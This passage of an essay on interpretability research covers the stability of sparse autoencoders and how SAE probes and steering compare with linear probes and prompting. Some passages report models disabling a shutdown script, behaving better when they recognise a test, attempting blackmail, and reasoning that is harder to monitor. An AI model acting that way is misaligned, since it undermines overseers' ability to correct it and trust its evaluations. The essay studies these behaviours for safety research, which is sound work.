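|---|---|---|
| Stability across seeds | 0.542 | 0.927 |
| Explained variance | 89.52% | 89.34% |
| Coherence | 0.728 | 0.973 |
| Stable rank | 141.6 | 5.89 |

The loss in reconstruction is tiny, but the last two rows show another drawback of the archetypal SAE. Coherence is usually defined as the highest cosine similarity between two features in the same dictionary, so the archetypal SAE's value means that it contains near-duplicates. Stable rank measures how evenly the features spread over different directions. By its usual definition, the archetypal SAE's value of 5.89 means that a single direction accounts for about 17% of the features' squared length, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE.

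Features that resemble one another are easier to match across dictionaries. The shared direction alone would give two unrelated features a cosine of only about 0.17, too low to explain a stability of 0.93, but near-duplicate features could contribute more. Initialization may also raise stability. In the published pseudocode, each dictionary starts as a copy of the first cluster centres on the list, so if the runs share that list, the features start in the same directions whatever the seed.

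A test with known answers gives better evidence that the archetypal features are real. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each SAE as many features as there were objects in the set. They checked how well the best single feature predicted whether an object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time and the TopK SAE 81%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK SAE had learned rather little.

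### New kinds of data

Fel and colleagues report that changing as little as 5% or 10% of the training data alters a standard dictionary much as a new random seed does. For larger shifts, another question is whether an existing dictionary still works on data it wasn't trained on.

Such a dictionary may fail to reconstruct the new activations, activate far too many features, or activate features whose labels no longer fit. Kravets and colleagues measured all three problems when they applied text dictionaries to visual tokens. Earlier work had suggested that visual tokens naturally come to fit a text dictionary in the deeper layers, but LLaMA 3.1 8B was an exception, so a text dictionary that works on visual tokens in one model may not work in another.

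They fitted the projection to the existing dictionary because retraining the dictionaries would have meant relabelling their features. They estimate that relabelling would take about half a million requests to a language model for Gemma 2 2B. The constraint slightly lowered the smallest model's scores on standard benchmarks but improved most scores for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

No comparable test seems to exist for dictionaries trained on photographs and applied to drawings. Counting how many features stay active would not be enough, because some should change. For a line drawing of a dog, a feature for fur texture should switch off, but a feature for dogs should stay on if the encoder represents drawn and photographed dogs similarly. Researchers could check whether it does with a probe trained only on photographs. If the probe identifies drawn dogs but the dog feature stays off, the dictionary is at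 fault.

The choice of training data matters even within one kind of data. Ghosh and colleagues trained some SAEs on randomly chosen activations and others on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The second group reconstructed activations less well but got higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. In Gemma 2 2B, the activations chosen for diversity were 19% to 29% larger than average, so the SAEs trained on them had learned from an unusual sample. An SAE can therefore look more interpretable while being less representative of what the model normally does.

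### New versions of the model

Developers often fine-tune or replace their models, and a dictionary trained on the old model may not fit the new one. This may be one reason SAE features helped so little on the fine-tuned models in *Pando*, but that benchmark doesn't show how much worse a dictionary fits after the model changes.

Two dictionaries for the same Llama 3 8B share only 30% of their features. So if a new dictionary trained on an updated model also shared 30% of its features with the old one, the update might not have changed any features.

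Starting both dictionaries from the same random weights reduces this noise but can also create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another team had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and its positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

Attribution methods face the same problem on a smaller scale. Qin and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning changes the evidence CLIP uses to answer questions about pictures. A difference between the attribution maps before and after fine-tuning is evidence of such a change only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the attribution method on the same model.

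*Pando* uses models trained to follow chosen rules, so researchers could use its setup to test both halves of robustness. They could take a model that decides by a car's brand, retrain it to decide by price, and check whether the explanation changes from brand to price. As a control, they could fine-tune another copy of the original model on an unrelated task, confirm that it still decides by brand, and check whether the explanation stays the same.

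### Artefacts or samples?

A feature that appears with one seed but not with the next may be an artefact of training. It may also be real, if there are more real features than one dictionary can hold and each run finds a different selection of them.

Paulo and Belrose lean towards the first view. They regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a list of the features the model uses. SAE training can get stuck in any of many imperfect solutions, and the seed influences which one it reaches.

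Their own results also give some support to the second view, because many unmatched features are easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature it was paired with in the other dictionary was almost unrelated (a similarity of 0.10). However, SAEs trained on untrained networks also yield features with good descriptions, so a clear description doesn't prove a feature is real.

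Paulo and Belrose's results rule out the most basic version of the sampling view, in which every real feature has the same 42% chance of being in any given dictionary. Under that assumption, the chance that a feature from one dictionary is missing from eight others is $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%. With nine seeds, they found that about 35% of features were in only one dictionary.

Features could differ in how likely they are to appear, with some turning up in almost every run and others in hardly any. In the GPT-2 experiments, about 1,600 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary reappeared in at most 5% of the other dictionaries. If each run drew these rare features at random from a fixed set, that set would need at least 32,000 features, about twice the size of the dictionary. Larger dictionaries should then capture more of the set and agree more. Paulo and Belrose instead found that agreement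 fell as dictionaries grew. This is evidence against the sampling view, but it isn't decisive, because rare features also need more training data.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose a third explanation, that two SAEs could divide the same region of activation space in different ways without either being wrong. Similarly, two cartographers could choose different axes for the same map, because any two perpendicular axes can describe every location. Ghosh and colleagues prove a compatible result. With enough data and successful training, two dictionaries converge if there is only one best set of features. If several sets are equally good, more data can't determine which one a training run will find.

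To show that this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features they learned for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although they stayed in much the same region.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features described another run's unstable features almost as well as their own. However, the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any vector's squared length, so the overlap needs to be judged against that baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that all unstable features arise in this way.

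They found that removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to make up for those features' lower activity. They also pooled the features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which then explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. However, some of its features became less stable during this training, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

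An experiment on a network trained with planted features could distinguish between the three views. Researchers would make some planted features rare and place others together in one plane, then train many dictionaries and examine the learned features that appear in only one of them. If these match rare planted features, the sampling view is right. If they are mixtures of planted features from the same plane, the dictionaries describe that plane with different axes, and if they match nothing, they are artefacts.

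Nobody has a list of a real vision-language model's true features to compare with. But researchers could test a feature that appears with only one seed by rotating it to other directions within the same region and steering the model with each direction at a strength that occurs naturally. They could also check how well each direction tracks a single attribute in edited pairs of pictures. A feature that the model uses should have a clearer effect than its rotated versions. If the rotated versions work just as well, the feature's label describes the dictionary's choice of axes rather than a unit of the model's computation.

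## Do interpretability methods beat simpler tools on practical tasks?

A feature that appears with only one random seed could still be useful, for example if it helps catch harmful requests. Researchers can therefore judge interpretability methods by what people can do with them. They give a method and a simpler tool the same task and compare the results. This requires knowing the right answers to the task, but not the true mechanism inside the model.

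The drawback of judging methods by practical tasks is that a tool can help without being faithful to the model. Suppose a model makes more false statements in long answers. A score that supposedly measures the shape of its circuits, but actually rises with answer length, would help detect false statements. A faithful explanation may also be irrelevant to the task. For example, a correct account of how a model recognises Mars would not help a developer stop it from miscounting fingers.

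### Detecting concepts in text

The best-known comparisons test SAEs on text-only models. The usual rival is a linear probe, which estimates the probability that an activation $x$ contains some concept:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. An SAE probe uses the same formula, but with a few SAE features in place of $x$. Since the SAE computes its features from $x$, they can't contain information that $x$ lacks. They can only present the information in $x$ in a more convenient form, which should matter most when the training examples are few, unreliable or unlike the cases the probe is later used on.

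The prediction by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that SAE probes would do better than linear probes on unfamiliar examples seems to have been largely false, according to its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team expected this advantage because a linear probe has thousands of weights, so it can pick up accidental patterns such as the phrasing of the training examples. A probe that uses only a few understandable features has less room to do so.

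The main evidence comes from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), members of that team, who tested how well probes could detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. The SAE probes did worse than the linear probes, which also took little compute. One possible reason is that SAEs split broad concepts into narrow ones. For example, a probe that relies on features for bombs and poisons may miss a request for help with fraud.

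Kantamneni and Engels (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, choosing four conditions in which SAEs ought to have an advantage: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Averaged over datasets, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) in all four.

SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but this helps only if researchers can tell in advance which ones. If an SAE probe is best for 15 datasets out of 100 and nobody knows which 15, the linear probe is still the sensible choice. Kantamneni and Engels therefore compared combinations of methods with and without SAE probes, and found that adding SAE probes brought no consistent improvement.

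They also tried using SAEs to find spurious correlations and poor-quality data, and to classify whole passages instead of single tokens. Each time, the SAE looked promising until they found a simple alternative that did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds to the doubts about reconstruction error as a guide to usefulness.

Earlier studies had been more favourable to SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels mention three in which SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and stop a language model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). But each study examined a single example in detail, and the quality of the baselines varied. On the bias task, simply deleting words from the input also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

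### Steering against prompting

To steer a text model, the obvious alternative is to tell it what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared the two approaches in *AxBench* (2025), using Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. The models had to work a given concept into their answers. An AI judge gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the original instruction and writing fluently, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

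$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

where $c$, $i$ and $f$ are the three scores. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, while one with a zero in any category scores 0. This penalises methods that force the concept into the text by making the rest incoherent.

Prompting worked best and fine-tuning came next, while SAEs were not competitive. *AxBench* also tested how well methods detect a concept. There, one of the best methods was simply to subtract the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it:

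$$v = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{no concept}]$$

Again, SAEs were not competitive.

The steering result depends partly on how SAE features are selected. *AxBench* picked each feature by its automatic description, which is based on the texts that activate it, but a feature that responds to a concept may do little to make the model produce that concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov selected features by their effect on the output, which made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. This narrows the gap to other internal methods, but prompting remains a strong alternative when the model follows instructions.

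Results are similar for the model's own neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons steer open text models about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

In all these tests, researchers know the concept in advance and can collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. This favours probes, which are trained on such examples. An SAE needs no labels, so it may be more useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for.

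Google DeepMind accepts this argument despite its negative results. SAEs helped researchers discover that language models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and that models can plan ahead. They also helped extract a hidden goal from a model. The team concludes that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but a researcher with a specific question should usually build a dataset for it.

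Discovery tasks can also test interpretability methods fairly. In the hidden-goal study, one group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and others tried to find it without being told what it was. This kind of test needs no labelled examples of the goal, and its result doesn't depend on how convincing an SAE feature looks. But it shows that the SAE helped only if an equally skilled group without one does worse. *Pando* made a similar comparison for hidden decision rules and found no reliable benefit from SAEs.

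### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025, the team proposed a pragmatic approach that goes beyond SAEs. The team's main aim is to help make AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) turn out well. It had been disappointed by its own and other people's progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks. It recommended that researchers instead choose a practical goal and a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that indicates progress towards that goal. It also recommended trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only where those fail.

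In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, and the researchers were able to investigate it without examining the model's activations. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

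In another example, tools for changing activations were essential, but the best one was very simple. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic edited the model's activations to subtract a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

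This result is useful but also hard to interpret. Steering may cause misbehaviour by suppressing the model's awareness of the test, or in some other way. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning the test without leading it to attempt blackmail, so the result depends on which direction researchers choose. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty.

Proxy tasks can also mislead when they are poorly designed. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on such a task and miss every lie that matters. The team recommends regularly looking for ways a method could succeed at a task without serving the goal behind it. It also counts falsifiable predictions as proxy tasks, such as the prediction that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. Testing these predictions measures whether an explanation is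 accurate, so the programme isn't limited to detection and steering.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. For most of its history, the team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team now focuses more on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The main tasks are to detect misaligned behaviour that is not stated in a model's output and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

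In Google DeepMind's Gemini case, reading the model's reasoning was enough, but Lindsey expects this method to become less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less suitable for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, methods that inspect activations could become more valuable because reading the model's reasoning will work less well.

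That argument is plausible, but it supports linear probes as much as it supports more elaborate tools. To show that a new monitor is worth using, researchers would need to compare it with a probe and with a person or model reading the text.

The team also still does basic research, increasingly at levels of description other than features and circuits. Anthropic has developed natural language autoencoders, which train Claude to translate its activations into readable text. Another project describes a "global workspace" in which the model holds thoughts that don't appear in its output, and a third studies representations of emotions. Such descriptions are much easier to use than a graph of thousands of features. However, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the model writing the text could make up the thoughts it is supposed to report, and that nobody can trace which part of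 the activation led to a given statement.

### The case for taking networks apart

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also argues more generally that choosing methods by task performance will favor those that score well, whether or not they explain anything, because methods that aim at understanding require more resources than simple tools. New instruments in other sciences face a similar problem, since they often perform worse at first than established ones.

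In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that people can rarely predict the benefits of important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have justified their work by listing applications expected within ten years. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements. Both can be right, since a field can make a few long-term bets. Google DeepMind says that researchers doing ambitious work should also demonstrate its value on tasks. It thinks an additional researcher will usually achieve more with the pragmatic approach, though it doesn't call for an end to ambitious work.

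The case for ambitious interpretability is weaker if large networks cannot be understood in detail. Google DeepMind notes that SAE reconstructions still contain error, which shows no sign of disappearing. It also mentions self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for an intervention and obscure what the changed part normally does.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the main obstacle was partly a misunderstanding. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, and many researchers blamed superposition. Cammarata instead blames flaws in the architecture and weak interpretation tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in the size of the model or its training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

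If Cammarata is right, some of the disappointment with SAEs comes from a poor choice of units, and full explanations may be more achievable than they seemed. But a network whose neurons are easy to name can still be hard to understand, because people also need to know how the neurons work together. The argument would be stronger if researchers used these neurons to predict failures that a simple probe misses.

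### A shared task for interpretability

Results are hard to compare when every team chooses its own task and baseline. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, propose a competition in which all entrants have the same task, predicting whether a text model that has solved a hard mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it. Entrants may use the model's weights, activations, word probabilities and visible behaviour.

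The organisers planned to use 180 problems from mathematics competitions, half of them never published. For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that computes the right answer when the details change. One problem concerns a triangle, and the program accepts new lengths for its sides. The organisers can then produce as many variants as they like, run the model on them and label the original solution:

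$$S(X,M,\Delta) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M \text{ fails on most variants of } X \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $X$ is the original problem, $M$ is the model and $\Delta$ is the kind of change. They leave out unclear cases, such as models that solve the original problem only some of the time.

This gives the competition something close to ground truth about the model's behaviour, though not about its mechanism. On a sample of the data for one eight-billion-parameter model, a probe on the activations reached 58.4% accuracy and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard deviations, 7.5 and 10.1 points, are too large to establish that confidence is the better signal, but an elaborate interpretability method would clearly have to beat the confidence-based classifier.

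Another alternative to interpretability is to generate a few variants of the problem, run the model on them and check whether its answers make sense. The rules allow behavioural evidence and up to an hour per problem on a machine with eight GPUs. Štefánik and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough. If a method that uses only behaviour does best, the competition will have measured robustness well without showing that interpretability helps.

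The hidden test set has 30 problems. With eight models, that makes 240 cases, so an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points even if all the cases were independent. Because each problem appears up to eight times, the cases are not independent, and small differences between entrants will mean little. The organisers scheduled the final ranking for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 or 12 December.

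### Hallucinations in a vision-language model

The competition and the SAE comparisons above cover only text. For vision-language models, a natural task is detecting hallucinations, such as a description of an object that isn't in the picture. Damianos and colleagues tried this in May 2026 with the transcoders they had trained for Gemma 3 4B.

They used 150 of the model's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. Based on annotations by GPT-5, they counted 100 answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. They then traced a circuit for each answer and described its structure with five numbers:

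- the average number of steps in a path
- the number of layers a path crosses
- the distance between the token positions at its two ends
- how evenly the activation is spread over the features
- the share of the single most active feature

The differences were small. The average distance between positions was 64.5 tokens for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones, and the most active feature's share was 5.3% for hallucinated answers and 5.0% for correct ones. A logistic regression on all five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it ranked a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 68% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and correct answers, was 60%.

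The only baselines were a random classifier, with an AUC of 0.55, and one that always predicts a hallucination, with 0.50. A random classifier should score 0.50 on average, so the extra 0.05 gives an idea of how far chance can shift a score in such a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.68 runs from about 0.59 to 0.77. The circuits probably contain some information about hallucinations, but it is unclear how much.

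It is also unclear whether that information has anything to do with circuits. The distance between positions had the greatest influence on the predictions, and it may partly reflect the length of the question and answer, so a classifier that uses only these lengths is a necessary control. Other obvious comparisons are the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, a linear probe on the same activations, and asking the model in a second request to check the answer against the picture. Damianos and colleagues do not claim that their method competes with detectors that use the model's output. Training the transcoders took about 238 GPU-hours (seven for each of 34 layers), whereas the word probabilities are available whenever the model answers.

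Tests of methods for reducing hallucinations should count omissions as well as false additions, because a model can hallucinate less by naming fewer objects. Suppose a caption names ten objects, two of which aren't in the picture. If steering makes the model name only four objects, all of them real, the hallucination rate falls from 20% to zero, but the caption also loses four real objects. An instruction to mention only what is clearly visible might have the same effect, so a fair comparison would include one.

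The evidence is somewhat better for image generators, because Xu and colleagues included simple baselines in their editing benchmark. One of them, the activation difference, beat single SAE features, much as the difference of averages did in *AxBench*.

Still, the results for text may not fully carry over to images. Reading a model's reasoning worked well for Gemini's shutdown problem, but vision-language models often leave visual cues out of their reasoning even when those cues determine the answer. Methods that look inside the model may therefore add more when the mistake is about a picture. Linear probes would have the same advantage, although researchers would have to decide which visual tokens to apply them to.
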